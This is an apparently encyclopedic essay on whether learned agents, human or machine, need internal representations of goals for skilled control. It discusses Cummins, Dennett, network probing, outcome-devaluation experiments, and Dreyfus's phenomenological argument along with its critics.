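# Whether learned agents need internal representations of goals to achieve skilled control

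## What it means for an agent to represent a goal

Skilled control means reliably producing an outcome by continuously adjusting one's actions as circumstances change. A tennis player has it when she returns a fast serve, and a trained robot arm has it when it picks up a cup from anywhere on a table. Neither has an obvious internal representation of the goal. The player has well under a second to act and usually does not think about where the racket should finish. The arm runs on a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers with no part labeled "cup in hand". Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether a learned agent (a person, animal or machine that learned how to act from experience) needs an internal state that stands for the outcome its actions aim at. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that expert action needs one.

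Both the player and the arm work in a control loop, in which they sense the situation, act, sense what has changed, and act again. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. The arm's policy is its neural network. Engineers often produce a policy through reward. The arm tries things, a scoring rule gives each try a number, and an algorithm adjusts the network's settings to make the behaviour that preceded high numbers more likely. Because engineers don't have to specify how to grasp a cup, they don't know in advance what the finished network contains. Researchers investigate its contents mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some quantity, such as the cup's position, from the network's internal activity. An intervention is a deliberate change to that activity, made to see whether behaviour changes accordingly.

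### Four things called "the goal"

People arguing about goals can easily confuse four meanings of the word, only the last of which refers to a goal representation. Someone who watches a robot arm grasp cups from many starting positions may say that grasping cups is its goal, meaning the outcome its behaviour tends towards. The engineer who trained the arm may mean the scoring rule, such as one point whenever a cup leaves the table. The operator may mean the typed instruction "pick up the blue cup". A scientist who examines the network may mean an internal state that carries information about the outcome and that the rest of the network uses as information about that outcome to select movements.

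In practice, these meanings do not always coincide. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a small maze one step at a time towards a goal square. In one version, they left a key in the maze but removed the door it opened. The model still reached the goal square in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves led towards the key. The instruction described well where the model tended to go, but it did not account for these moves towards the key.

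An agent can also have a training score and a matching tendency without representing a goal. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works on a floor of a hundred tiles, and its policy is a list with one direction per tile. Training rewards it for reaching its charging dock, and eventually every entry points along a shortest route there. The vacuum can then reach the dock from any tile, but the list contains only entries like "tile 37: left", none of which represents the dock. If someone moves the dock across the room, the vacuum still drives to the old location.

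In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) imagines directions to his house that consist only of lefts, rights and counts of intersections and houses. Anyone who follows them will get there, but someone who only reads two such sets of directions, without a map, can't even tell whether they lead to the same house. The information about where the house is lies as much in the layout of the streets as in the directions. Cummins calls this kind of information domain-implicit.

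### Four systems and how to redirect them

A good way to find where a system stores its goal, if it stores one, is to ask what we would have to change to make it pursue a different goal.

Take a thermostat with a fixed set point, of the sort that sits inside a cheap water heater. A metal strip bends as it warms and breaks an electrical contact at 60 degrees. If anything stands for 60 degrees, it is the gap between the strip and the contact, and that gap is also just a part of the switch. To redirect the heater one has to bend metal. (The Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that holds a steam engine at a steady speed, raises the same question.)

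Adding a dial gives the device a part that varies only with the target. A person can read the target off the dial without waiting to see what the water does, and can change the target by turning the dial, without altering the rest of the mechanism.

A chess endgame table lists the best move for every position that can arise with a handful of pieces on the board. Programmers use the goal of checkmate to compute the table, working backwards from mated positions, but the finished table can be used without reference to that goal. Looking up the current position and playing the move listed next to it gives perfect play. No entry stands for checkmate. To get moves for a different goal, such as getting one's own king mated as fast as possible, the programmers would have to compute all the entries again.

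A program that searches for a stated target, by contrast, holds a description of the target in memory. It generates possible moves, predicts the position each would lead to, and compares those positions with the description. If someone overwrites the description, the program chooses its next move to reach the new target. But the program must be able to predict where moves lead, which the table never has to do.

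The dial and the stored description hold the goal explicitly, in a distinct state that one can read and change separately. In the fixed thermostat and the endgame table, the goal is implicit and exists only in how the whole system responds. Explicitness has little to do with how good a system is, since the endgame table plays perfectly without an explicit goal and even a very simple thermostat with a dial has one.

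We can't tell from a trained network's architecture where it falls on this scale. Its designers didn't build in an adjustable goal setting, but training might have produced one. A goal-conditioned policy receives a goal as an input and must act differently for different goals, so its goal can at least be set from outside. How the network processes that input, and whether it keeps the goal in a single internal representation, are separate questions.

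### The chess program and its queen

People often describe implicit goals as if they were explicit, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this was justified. In his best-known example, which Cummins quotes, the designer of a chess program says of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful because anyone who takes it seriously can expect to chase that queen around the board. But Dennett says that nothing in the rival program means anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerges from routines that deal with other things.

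Cummins begins his reply by cautioning that we should look at what a system constructs while it runs, not only at the text of its program. The same caution applies to neural networks. A rule such as "in circumstance C, adopt the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece" doesn't mention the queen, but when the program applies it in the opening, it writes down the goal of deploying the queen, which makes the designer's remark true. Cummins calls this case boring, but the remark would also fit several quite different machines that never construct such a goal.

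One chess machine considers its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and turns to the queen only when no lesser piece has a good enough move. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which suits the middle of the game, but few moves are aggressive early on, so it reaches the queen far too soon. The information here is control-implicit, meaning it lies in the order in which the program does things. Cummins's simpler case is a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply, so the fact that it has reached the capacitors carries the information that the power is fine. Another chess machine has poor tactics for seizing the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Early queen deployment is then domain-implicit, just as a house's location is implicit in directions that lead there, and Cummins points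 out that it is really the opponent's goal. A third machine contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". It executes the instruction without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching.

The same sentence describes all of these machines, but repairing them would mean reweighting the scoring in one, fixing the centre tactics in another, and deleting the instruction to bring out the queen in the third. They would also behave differently in some games. Against a weak opponent, nothing would lead the machine with bad centre tactics to bring out its queen, while the one with the instruction would still do so.

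Dennett's *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988) uses the label Intentional Realism for Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs and desires are "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". On that view, a description can predict behavior without identifying its cause. "It thinks it should" identifies what causes the program to move its queen forward only if the program contains a state with that content and that state causes the move. Fodor allowed for exceptions, and a defender of Dennett can answer that a pattern this dependable is a fact about the program whether or not it has a location. That answer is fair for someone who only has to play against the program, but much less satisfying for someone who has to alter it or wants to know what it will do against an opponent unlike any it has met.

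Cummins takes a position between the two. He denies that the machine with the instruction believes anything about queens, because it cannot use the rule as a premise in reasoning and no evidence could count for or against the rule. But he also holds that executed rules are the fundamental explanation of behaviour, since stored knowledge has no effect until a system executes a rule that uses it. This is a problem for the view that goals must be explicit at every level. Even the search program, which stores its target explicitly in memory, executes the rule "compare each position with the target" without representing it. No agent could represent everything that its success depends on, so the open question is whether a skilled agent must represent any of its goals.

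He also gives an example closer to human skill. A novice whose appliance won't start has the goal of starting it, remembers that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infers that she should check the plug. An expert seems to have compressed all this into the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". A system that runs on the compressed rule is faster and makes different sorts of errors, and the rule no longer includes the goal of getting the appliance to work. One could think of the tennis return in the same way, as a long list of compressed rules from which practice has removed the goal.

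### When a state counts as a representation

Philosophers usually call an inner state a representation of something only if it meets four conditions. The state must carry information about the thing by varying with it. The system must use the state for that information. The state must be capable of being wrong about the thing. And the system must be able to use the state when the thing is absent.

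A state can easily carry information without representing anything. The temperature of the arm's motor carries information about how heavy the cup is, but perhaps nothing in the arm ever uses it. For this reason, a state counts as a representation only if the system also uses the information it carries.

Cummins notes that the philosopher Fred Dretske used "information" in such a way that a system can have the information that something is so only if it is so. Representation has to be looser than that, because a representation can be false. An unachieved goal, however, is not a mistake. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a freezing room is not wrong about anything. But the part of the state that specifies the target can be wrong. If a robot arm's internal record puts the cup ten centimetres too far left, the gripper closes on air, and the record explains why it closed there. Explicit states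 are not the only ones open to error. If Cummins's directions take a visitor to the bus depot instead of the intended destination, the visitor can fairly complain of wrong information, although the directions never stated a location.

Almost any goal meets the absence condition, because an outcome that an agent is still working towards hasn't happened yet. A stricter version requires the state to persist when nothing in view indicates the target, as when someone slides a box in front of the cup. A tennis player can watch the ball for most of its flight, so sport is a convenient example for those who doubt that skill involves representation.

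A state could pass all four and the word "representation" might still add nothing to the explanation. William Ramsey raises this worry in *Representation Reconsidered*, where he challenges theorists of the mind to explain how a given structure or state actually serves as a representation. He calls this the job description challenge. In the chapter *Representation in classical computational theories*, he applies it to the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules. Defenders of that theory commonly treat the symbols as scientific counterparts of everyday beliefs and desires. Ramsey argues that this defence backfires by raising doubt about whether the symbols are representations at all. He thinks they are, but because of the role they play in the theory's own explanations, not because they resemble beliefs.

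The challenge separates the four systems fairly well. Saying that the fixed thermostat's gap "represents 60 degrees" explains nothing beyond the fact that the strip breaks the contact at 60 degrees. With the dial, the label "represents" adds a little, because it explains why turning this one part, and no other, changes the temperature at which the water settles. In the search program, the label adds a lot. The program picks a move because the predicted position matches the stored description, so we can't explain the choice without saying what the description describes.

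For neural networks, the conditions of information and use have become something that an experimenter can check. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, work through the case of a robot vacuum. The real living room, *w*, reaches the network through a camera as an image, *x*. Partway through, the network's activity is *z* = *f*₁(*x*), and the remaining layers turn that activity into motor commands, *f*₂(*z*). Let φ(*w*) be the vacuum's true position on a floor plan. The network contains a model of that position if some simple function *g*, typically a linear one, recovers it from the activity:

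*g*(*f*₁(*x*)) = φ(*w*)

The function *g* is the probe. It must be simple, because a complex enough *g* could work out the position by itself, and its success would then tell us little about the network. Li and colleagues add that the network has *learned* the model only if no equally simple function could read the position straight from the image. Meeting both requirements still doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. To test that, the experimenter has to alter the network's activity so that *g* returns a different position, and see whether the vacuum steers as if it were at that position.

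They wrote this definition for states of the world, and they don't consider accuracy alone enough to show that a system has a model. They point out that a lookup table could predict every board in tic-tac-toe, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. The same method can be applied to goals instead of positions, but it is informative only where the goal varies, because a probe learns from variation. If the vacuum has always had one dock in the same place, a probe that always answers "the dock, by the door" will be right every time, even if it is attached to something that represents nothing.

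### Outcome devaluation, a test from behaviour

An agent's successes and failures are not enough to determine its goal. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent that consistently fails may only lack the ability to succeed, and that a system with quite different internal goals may produce the expected behaviour when that happens to be useful. Animal psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to bring it. Or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the press, because reward has strengthened the connection between them.

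Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to test whether an animal's action depends on a representation of its outcome. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Afterwards they paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats ate fewer of them. For a comparison group, the pellets and the illness were not paired. In the standard form of the test, the rats then return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If pellets still arrived, a rat could learn afresh that pressing leads to something unpleasant. Without them, a drop in pressing has to come from combining two things the rat learned separately, that the lever produces the pellets and that the pellets are now bad.

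Rats press less for the devalued food after moderate training, but Dickinson and colleagues later showed that they keep pressing for it after extensive training. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit, meaning that the setting triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value. These rats may still know what the lever produces, since the test shows only that this knowledge isn't controlling the press.

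Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people behave like the rats, which would support the idea that practice removes the goal from skilled action. But in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people by overtraining, and failed each time.

In the first experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to the wrists. One group had two practice trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Responses to the signal for the disconnected electrodes fell by 74 per cent, against 2 per cent for the live ones, and the extra practice made no reliable difference. A version with loud noises used up to 96 trials per signal over two days. The effect of training narrowly missed significance,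 but the most practised group was no more habit-bound than the least practised. In a coin-collecting game, people responded almost identically to pictures they had practised 160 times and those they had practised 32 times.

The remaining two experiments repeated the Tricomi procedure as closely as possible, in New York and in Amsterdam. The 64 New York volunteers pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos and then ate one of the two until they wanted no more. By then the one-day group had made an average of 1,897 presses and the three-day group 8,642. Both groups shifted their pressing away from the food they had just eaten, by about the same amount. The Amsterdam experiment also found no effect of training. These results deserve more weight than those of the shock experiment, in which participants had only 33 trials of practice and the data barely favoured "no effect" over "some effect". The New York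 data favoured "no effect" by about four to one.

Later studies also found that extra training made no difference, but researchers disagree about why. In experiments by Pool and colleagues, and separately by Gera and colleagues, most participants kept pressing for the devalued food after one day of training as well as after three. Both groups concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect instead that the devaluation was too weak, because a person who is too full to eat snacks now may still press for them to eat later, and she is then acting on a goal. They replaced the food with money, so that a devalued outcome meant a loss, and tested 107 students. Training again had no effect. Most people adjusted their behaviour, and those who did not were more often people on whom the devaluation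 had not worked or who had misunderstood the instructions. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habits with a different method, in which responding starts to *prevent* the reward.

People do fall back on habits under time pressure. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants gave the old response when they had to react very fast, but followed the current goal when they had longer to prepare. This matters for the tennis player, who is always short of time. On this evidence, time pressure can separate an action from its outcome, at least briefly, while thousands of repetitions don't.

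Outcome devaluation tests whether the value of an outcome governs an agent's choice of action, including whether to act at all. It doesn't test how the agent controls the movement once it has begun. A player might decide to hit crosscourt because she wants the point, but produce the stroke without representing a goal. She might also choose the shot by reflex and then use a stored target to guide the stroke.

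The same test applies to machines. If someone changes the target in the search program's memory, its moves change at once. The endgame table has no target to change, so it would keep playing for checkmate even if its programmer no longer wanted that. A policy trained by reward and then frozen is in much the same position as the table, unless it has an input that can carry information about the outcome, because the scoring rule was used only during training.

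### What "need" can mean

The claim that skilled agents need goal representations can mean that skilled control without one is logically impossible. The endgame table refutes this version, because any task with a finite list of situations has a table that performs it perfectly. The refutation is valid but matters little, since few people who believe in goal representations meant to deny that such tables are possible.

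A more serious claim is that agents need goal representations to handle some range of tasks. If the vacuum's dock can be on any of the hundred tiles, the vacuum needs a hundred lists of a hundred directions, or 10,000 entries. If it must also visit two other tiles in a set order on the way, it needs about a million lists. Something in the vacuum must also select the right list, and whatever does so already varies with the goal, much as the dial does. Real rooms aren't divided into tiles, which makes listing every case harder still. With limited memory, an agent that keeps succeeding across enough different tasks seems bound to hold something compact that tracks its current goal. How much variety is enough, and how much the agent must then contain, are mathematical questions. So is whether the agent also needs a world model, meaning enough information to predict how its surroundings respond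 to its actions.

The claim may instead be only about what training tends to produce. Training might give a network a goal state that works something like a dial because small adjustments can easily produce one, even where a big enough table would have worked. It might also fail to produce one where it would have helped. Only examining actual networks and brains can settle this, and the answer may differ from one to the next. Finding a goal state in one robot's network does not show that the robot needed it, and a flawless endgame table is not evidence about what happens inside a tennis player.

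## The argument from how expert action feels

The endgame table plays perfectly without representing checkmate, but we can't learn anything about people from that. The Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, thought we could learn how people act skilfully by attending to what skilled action is like for them. He worked in phenomenology, which starts from careful descriptions of experience. Drawing mainly on the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that neither learning nor skilled action requires representations in the mind or brain. He called absorbed expert activity without deliberation "skilful coping".

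Dreyfus doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it comes to this:

1. An expert distinguishes a very large number of situations, and each draws a fitting response from her.
2. While she acts, she feels at most a tension, which lessens as she gets closer to the best relation between her body and the situation.
3. She cannot say what that best relation is, and she doesn't need to know.
4. There is a mechanism by which a brain could bring her to it without representing it.
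5. So skilled action needs no representation of its goal, in the mind or in the brain.

Dreyfus accepts that beginners represent their goals when they follow instructions, and that experts do so when something interrupts them. He disagrees with philosophers who think that an expert acting without interruption must be doing what the beginner does, only faster and unconsciously.

### From novice to expert

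Dreyfus and his brother Stuart divided skill learning into five stages, which Dreyfus illustrates with a driver and a chess player. A novice follows rules about features anyone can recognise without experience. The driver changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. The chess player learns what each piece is worth and exchanges pieces whenever she would capture more value than she loses. In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus adds that such rules give poor results by themselves. The car stalls on a hill, and an opponent can trap the chess player by sacrificing a piece.

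An advanced beginner has seen enough examples to recognise things that no rule defines well, such as a weakened king's side in chess or the sound of a straining engine. Soon there are too many of these to attend to. The competent performer copes by choosing a plan and using it to decide what to ignore. If the chess player decides to attack the king, she can ignore the weaknesses that the attack creates in her own position. The driver on a curved off-ramp weighs up his speed and the road surface, decides that he is going too fast, and chooses whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. Because they chose their plans, they feel responsible when the plans fail. Dreyfus thinks they need this emotional involvement to improve, because it strengthens the responses that worked.

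A proficient driver approaching a wet curve sees at once that he is going too fast but still has to decide what to do about it. A proficient chess player sees that she should attack and then calculates how. An expert immediately sees both what needs to be done and how to do it. An expert driver's foot simply lifts off the accelerator, and a grandmaster has a compelling sense of the best move. Strong players can take only five to ten seconds a move without playing much worse, and Dreyfus cites an estimate that a master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position.

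In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus also describes an experiment that he and his brother tried. Julio Kaplan, a former international junior champion, played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own over a series of games, and his play still looked strategic. Dreyfus concludes that an expert who responds to each position as experience has taught him will achieve his past objectives without having them in mind as goals, consciously or unconsciously.

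Kaplan's games are decent evidence that strong fast chess doesn't need conscious calculation, though they come from one player. They aren't evidence about the unconscious mind, because adding numbers occupies a person's attention and Kaplan could have represented a plan without attending to it. Gottlieb, in *Know-how, procedural knowledge, and choking under pressure*, criticises Dreyfus for assuming that representation requires reflection and attention.

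Dreyfus uses Merleau-Ponty's term "intentional arc" for the loop through which experience builds up a skill. When a learner's response to a situation has an unsatisfactory result, she comes to distinguish such situations more finely, and each kind then calls for a more exact response. Her learning shows up in how the world looks to her. Dreyfus contrasts this with the view of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, that we expect an object seen from the front to have a back because it reminds us of similar objects. Merleau-Ponty objected that anything is similar to anything else in countless ways, so we would already have to see an object as the kind of thing it is before it could remind us of the right earlier ones. For Dreyfus, the experienced driver sees that a curve is too sharp for his speed without first recalling other curves.

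This is a good objection to the idea that experts work by looking up old cases. But it concerns how past experience affects present perception. A driver could see the curve directly, with no memories involved, and still have an internal state that specifies the speed he is slowing down to.

### Maximal grip, from the picture gallery to the brain

Dreyfus accounts for the goal itself with maximal grip, Merleau-Ponty's term for the body's tendency to move towards the best available relation to its situation. In a gallery, we move to a distance where we can see both the whole picture and its parts. When we pick something up, we adjust our fingers to get a good hold. We do both without thinking, and few of us could say how far from the picture we stood.

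Dreyfus's main example is tennis. A beginner, or a player having a bad day, tries to keep her eye on the ball and her racket perpendicular to the court. An absorbed expert feels her arm go up as though drawn into place, and her racket takes an angle she may not be aware of. Dreyfus describes her as completing a gestalt, a whole whose parts fit together, made up here of the court, the running opponent and the approaching ball. She senses only whether she is getting closer to completing it. He also claims that she *could not* represent the completed gestalt, because she doesn't know what she does when she returns the ball.

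To make this credible, he borrows an analogy from Merleau-Ponty. A soap bubble starts as a misshapen film. Each bit of soap responds to local forces, and the film becomes a sphere, although the sphere played no part in causing this. The bubble shows that a system can reliably reach a result that nothing in it specifies. It is a weaker model of learning, because soap forms a sphere without practice. The player's stroke ends where it does because earlier strokes that ended there worked, so past achievements of the goal are among the causes of what she does now.

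Dreyfus admits that his claim still seems like magic, and he explains why with the children's game of "hot" and "cold". The searcher can follow the clues without knowing where they lead, but the player who calls them out has to know where the object is hidden. If the tennis player feels herself getting warmer, it seems that something in her brain must know where she is going.

Dreyfus takes his answer from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. As Dreyfus presents Freeman's theory, an animal's successes and failures change the strengths of the connections between its neurons. When the animal meets a similar situation again, the sensory input sets off a burst of activity across a whole region of its brain. Some patterns of activity take more energy to maintain than others, so we can picture the possible patterns as a landscape of peaks and valleys, whose shape depends on the connections. The activity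 tends towards lower energy, like a ball rolling into a valley, and causes movements as it does so. The state it tends towards is an attractor, and the slopes leading to it are its basin of attraction. Dreyfus supposes that the player feels the pull of the slope as tension.

The slope gives her more than "hot" or "cold", because it also gives a direction. It does so without anything representing the bottom of the valley, just as a river finds its way downhill without a map. In the simplest system of this kind, if *x* is the current activity and *E*(*x*) its energy, the activity changes according to

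d*x*/d*t* = −∇*E*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the downhill slope at the present position. The location of the bottom, *x*\*, doesn't appear in it. (Freeman's attractors are chaotic, so his activity never comes to rest at a single point, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

### Does the feeling show how it works?

Even if Dreyfus has described the expert's experience correctly, something in her brain may still represent the goal. We recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without experiencing how we do it, and nobody concludes from this that the brain does nothing complicated.

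Dreyfus himself describes Air Force instructors who taught trainee pilots a rule for the order in which to scan their instruments, and who believed they followed it themselves. When psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated flight, the instructors were not following that rule and didn't seem to be following any other. Dreyfus takes this to show that the instructors were pursuing something they could not have had as a goal. But the example also shows that experts can be wrong about how they do what they do. If the instructors' impression of following a rule was mistaken, a tennis player's impression of having no goal might be too.

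Dreyfus replies, according to White's *Hubert Dreyfus*, that philosophers read hidden representations or unnoticed deliberation into expertise because they are committed to a deliberative picture of action, not because they have looked carefully at experts. White compares them to people who try to understand a working engine by looking under the bonnet of a car that has broken down. It is fair to ask for positive evidence of a hidden goal before believing in one, but this only puts the burden of proof on the other side. Experience can't show that such evidence will never be found. The claim about the brain therefore depends almost entirely on Freeman's mechanism.

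### The goal in the valley

Dreyfus concedes that one could call the attractor a representation "only in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action on that basis. This understates how much the attractor resembles a representation. If training has left several valleys, which one the activity enters depends on the situation and carries information about what has worked there. The system uses that information, because its activity follows the valley. The valley also exists before the activity reaches the bottom, and it can be wrong. A player who has practised on slow courts and moves to a fast one will, for a while, be drawn into strokes that come too late.

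The attractor is part of the landscape rather than a separate component, so changing where the player's stroke tends would require reshaping the landscape through practice, much as redirecting the robot vacuum means rewriting its list. The goal is therefore implicit, in the sense used for the thermostat and the endgame table. An implicit goal falls well short of a stored description, but it is still much more than Dreyfus wanted to allow.

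A mechanism that represents the goal explicitly can also produce a valley. Suppose a landscape has the shape *E*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *x*\*)², whose downhill slope is *x*\* − *x*. One mechanism can produce that slope by storing the target *x*\* in one place and subtracting the current state from it, like the thermostat with a dial. Another can produce the same slope from thousands of connection strengths, none of which stands for the target. The ball rolls the same way in both cases, so even if we knew that a player's brain activity settled into an attractor, we would not yet know whether her brain represents the goal explicitly.

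The difference matters most when the same situation can go with different goals. Dreyfus says that the expert "sees what needs to be achieved", so on his own account the expert stops deliberating about the goal but still sees it. He could answer that she sees it as something the situation demands. This works well for the wet curve, because nearly every driver wants to stay on the road. But a grandmaster who needs only a draw to win the tournament sees the same board as she would if she needed a win. The move that suits her is often different, so her choice must also depend on something in her.

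Dreyfus thought that trained neural networks store skill without representations. He added that in more sophisticated networks the response depends on both the input and the network's initial activity, which he suggested might correspond to the expectations and perspective that the expert brings to the situation. An internal state that varies with what the expert is trying to do, and that helps to select her response, is a strong candidate for a goal representation. Dreyfus could still deny that anyone can pick out the part of the activity that means "a draw is enough". Experiments would be needed to find out whether that is true of a particular network or brain.

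### Who keeps score while the skill is being learned?

Dreyfus recognizes that learning poses a problem for his view. If a learner changes her response whenever the result is unsatisfactory, it seems she must already represent the goal in order to compare her results with it.

Dreyfus replies in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition* that success in everyday learning often does mean achieving a goal the learner represented beforehand. But he thinks that a simulated learner trained by reward, which starts with a goal and reports of its successes and failures, gradually acquires the equivalent of a sense of how it is doing at each moment, and no longer needs to represent the goal. Engineers call such a learned estimate a value function. One trained for the robot vacuum might rate tile 37 above tile 36 without storing the dock's position. So Dreyfus is right that a learner can improve, and can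 even track its own improvement, without an explicit goal.

A learner still needs some way to register success, however. In training by reward, the researcher decides what counts as success. For a living agent, Dreyfus thinks satisfaction does this, and in *The Current Relevance* he explains satisfaction as the sense of equilibrium that comes with coping well. His account of why people generalise from their experience in similar ways also relies partly on satisfaction. He argues that we have similar brains, encounter things in a similar order, meeting those within reach early and often, and find the same sorts of result satisfying.

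A feeling of equilibrium can't be the whole measure of success in tennis. *Doing without representation* (Webber 2002) reports Dreyfus's own observation that a shot may feel right because it accords with the player's training and still not go over the net, while an awkward shot may go over. If a player learned only from the feeling, she would never correct a stroke that felt right but always landed long. She has to take account of where the ball went. A signal that the last stroke was bad, such as a coach's groan, might be enough, but then the coach would represent the goal. A player who practises alone against a wall has to tell good results from bad ones herself, and it is hard to see how she could do so without some internal standard for where the ball should go. Once she has learned the stroke, she may no longer need that standard to play it.

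### Searle and the direction of causation

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, held the kind of view that Dreyfus opposes. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, find two basic claims in Searle's view that many analytic philosophers share. The first is that nobody can act intentionally without having a mental state that represents her goal. The second is that this state causes the agent's movement. Searle added that the state can exist whether or not the agent acts, that she experiences her action as causing her movement, and that she knows what she is doing without having to observe herself.

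Searle supported this by comparing someone who moves her arm with someone whose arm moves because an electrode is stimulating her brain. The movement may be the same, but according to Searle the second person lacks an intention-in-action, which he understood as a sense of causing the movement in order to achieve an aim.

Dreyfus replies that we can experience ourselves as passive in two different ways. The electrode compels the arm to move, whereas the tennis player *lets* the situation move her. She could stop if she wanted to, so the stroke is still hers. She experiences the court and the ball as drawing the movement out of her, and does not experience an intention causing it. Dreyfus accepts that Searle's analysis fits deliberate action but denies that it fits skilful coping.

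This is a convincing description of absorbed play, and it undermines Searle's claim about what acting feels like. But a mental state may still cause the movement, because how causation feels is a poor guide to how it works. A thirsty person may feel that a glass of water draws her hand towards it, but she wouldn't have reached for it if she hadn't been thirsty.

Searle made a related objection. He called whatever has to happen for an action to succeed its conditions of satisfaction, and he held that the agent need not have them in mind. Kelly (2005), in *Closing the Gap*, quotes him drawing a comparison with the sentence "The King of France is bald". On Bertrand Russell's analysis, the sentence is true only if there is exactly one king of France and he is bald. Someone who says the sentence isn't thinking of this analysis, and Searle asks why she should be. On this view, we can't learn the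 conditions of satisfaction of the tennis player's action from a description of her experience, however accurate.

Dreyfus accepts a minimal version of this, since a stroke can succeed or fail, but he denies that the conditions for success have to be in the mind as its content. White cites Joseph Rouse's distinction between accounts of what is actually present or operative in a performance and accounts of the standards by which one can properly assess it. Rouse was writing about concepts, and he thought that Dreyfus could challenge only accounts of what is present. The same goes for goals. "She was trying to hit the line" may give the standard for judging a stroke without describing anything inside the player. But Searle claimed that the conditions of satisfaction are the content of a state inside her that causes the movement.

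Searle's Connection Principle says that every unconscious intentional state must be accessible to consciousness, at least in principle. Kelly argues that Searle can't combine this with the claim that the content of a mental state goes beyond anything its owner could be conscious of. Kelly makes this argument mainly about seeing, but it also applies to tennis. If the player could never bring the best position of her racket to mind, then under the Connection Principle that position can't be part of the content of her intention. Dreyfus therefore has a strong case against Searle, but not against a neuroscientist who never accepted the principle and believes that the motor system specifies the racket's position.

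Gehrman and Schwenkler ask whether how expert action feels is enough to support an alternative to the two basic claims. They suggest reading Dreyfus as trying to show that the standard account of action is optional by offering another that is at least as plausible. That position is more defensible than his 2002 claim that Freeman's work supported the case against representation at the neurological level too.

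### Which representations the argument rules out

*Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, which published the paper in 2002, also printed several replies. One commentator praised the paper and criticised philosophers for assuming that talk of beliefs and desires needs scientific vindication, and that only content in the brain could provide it. Another argued that the performances Dreyfus describes do involve representations, and that these are particular parts of a person that help explain what she does, rather than overall states of the organism that explain very little. The other respondents included Andy Clark (2002), in *Skills, spills and the nature of mindful action*, Louise Antony (2002), in *How to play the flute*, and Georges Rey (2002), in *Problems with Dreyfus' dialectic*, who cites Nisbett and Wilson's paper on how unreliably people report the causes of their own behaviour.

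Dreyfus (2002) answered them in the same issue, in *Refocusing the question*. In the subtitle, he asks whether there can be skilful coping without "propositional representations or brain representations", and the two need separate answers. A propositional representation has content that a sentence could state and a person could use in reasoning, such as the belief that the racket should be perpendicular to the court, whereas a brain representation need not resemble a sentence.

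Webber, writing in the same year, makes the most useful reply on this point. He argues that Dreyfus's evidence counts only against conceptual representations, which a person can connect by inference with her other beliefs, and not against nonconceptual ones. A nonconceptual representation still specifies a possible state of affairs, but the person who has it can't put it into words or infer anything from it.

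Dreyfus says that a stroke can feel more or less right, whereas an intention is simply fulfilled or not. Webber answers that a representation might specify an ideal movement, which the actual movement matches more or less closely. Dreyfus also points out that the player can't say what she does with her racket, but we should expect this if she represents it nonconceptually. The same reply applies to people in a lift, who move to a comfortable distance from one another without knowing what that distance is or that it differs between countries.

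The hardest of Dreyfus's cases is Schneider, a brain-damaged former soldier whom Merleau-Ponty discusses. Schneider could grasp his own nose when asked to, but not point to it. Dreyfus reasons that if Schneider had represented where his nose was in order to grasp it, he could have used the same representation to point. Webber replies that this follows only for a conceptual representation, which a person can use for different tasks. Schneider might have had a nonconceptual representation that served only for grasping.

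This reply risks making representations too easy to find. If a representation can be unreportable, usable for only one task and closed to inference, a defender can claim to find one behind any performance, perhaps even behind the soap bubble. Webber shows that Freeman's model *can* be read as a model of nonconceptual representation, but he gives no evidence that it should be. Çavuş and Yoshimi, in *A Pluralist Approach to Merleau-Pontian Cognitive Science*, are more specific and describe states that an experimenter can look for. They say that habits and skilled movements use internal states that reliably indicate particular stimuli, and they think this is compatible with Merleau-Ponty.

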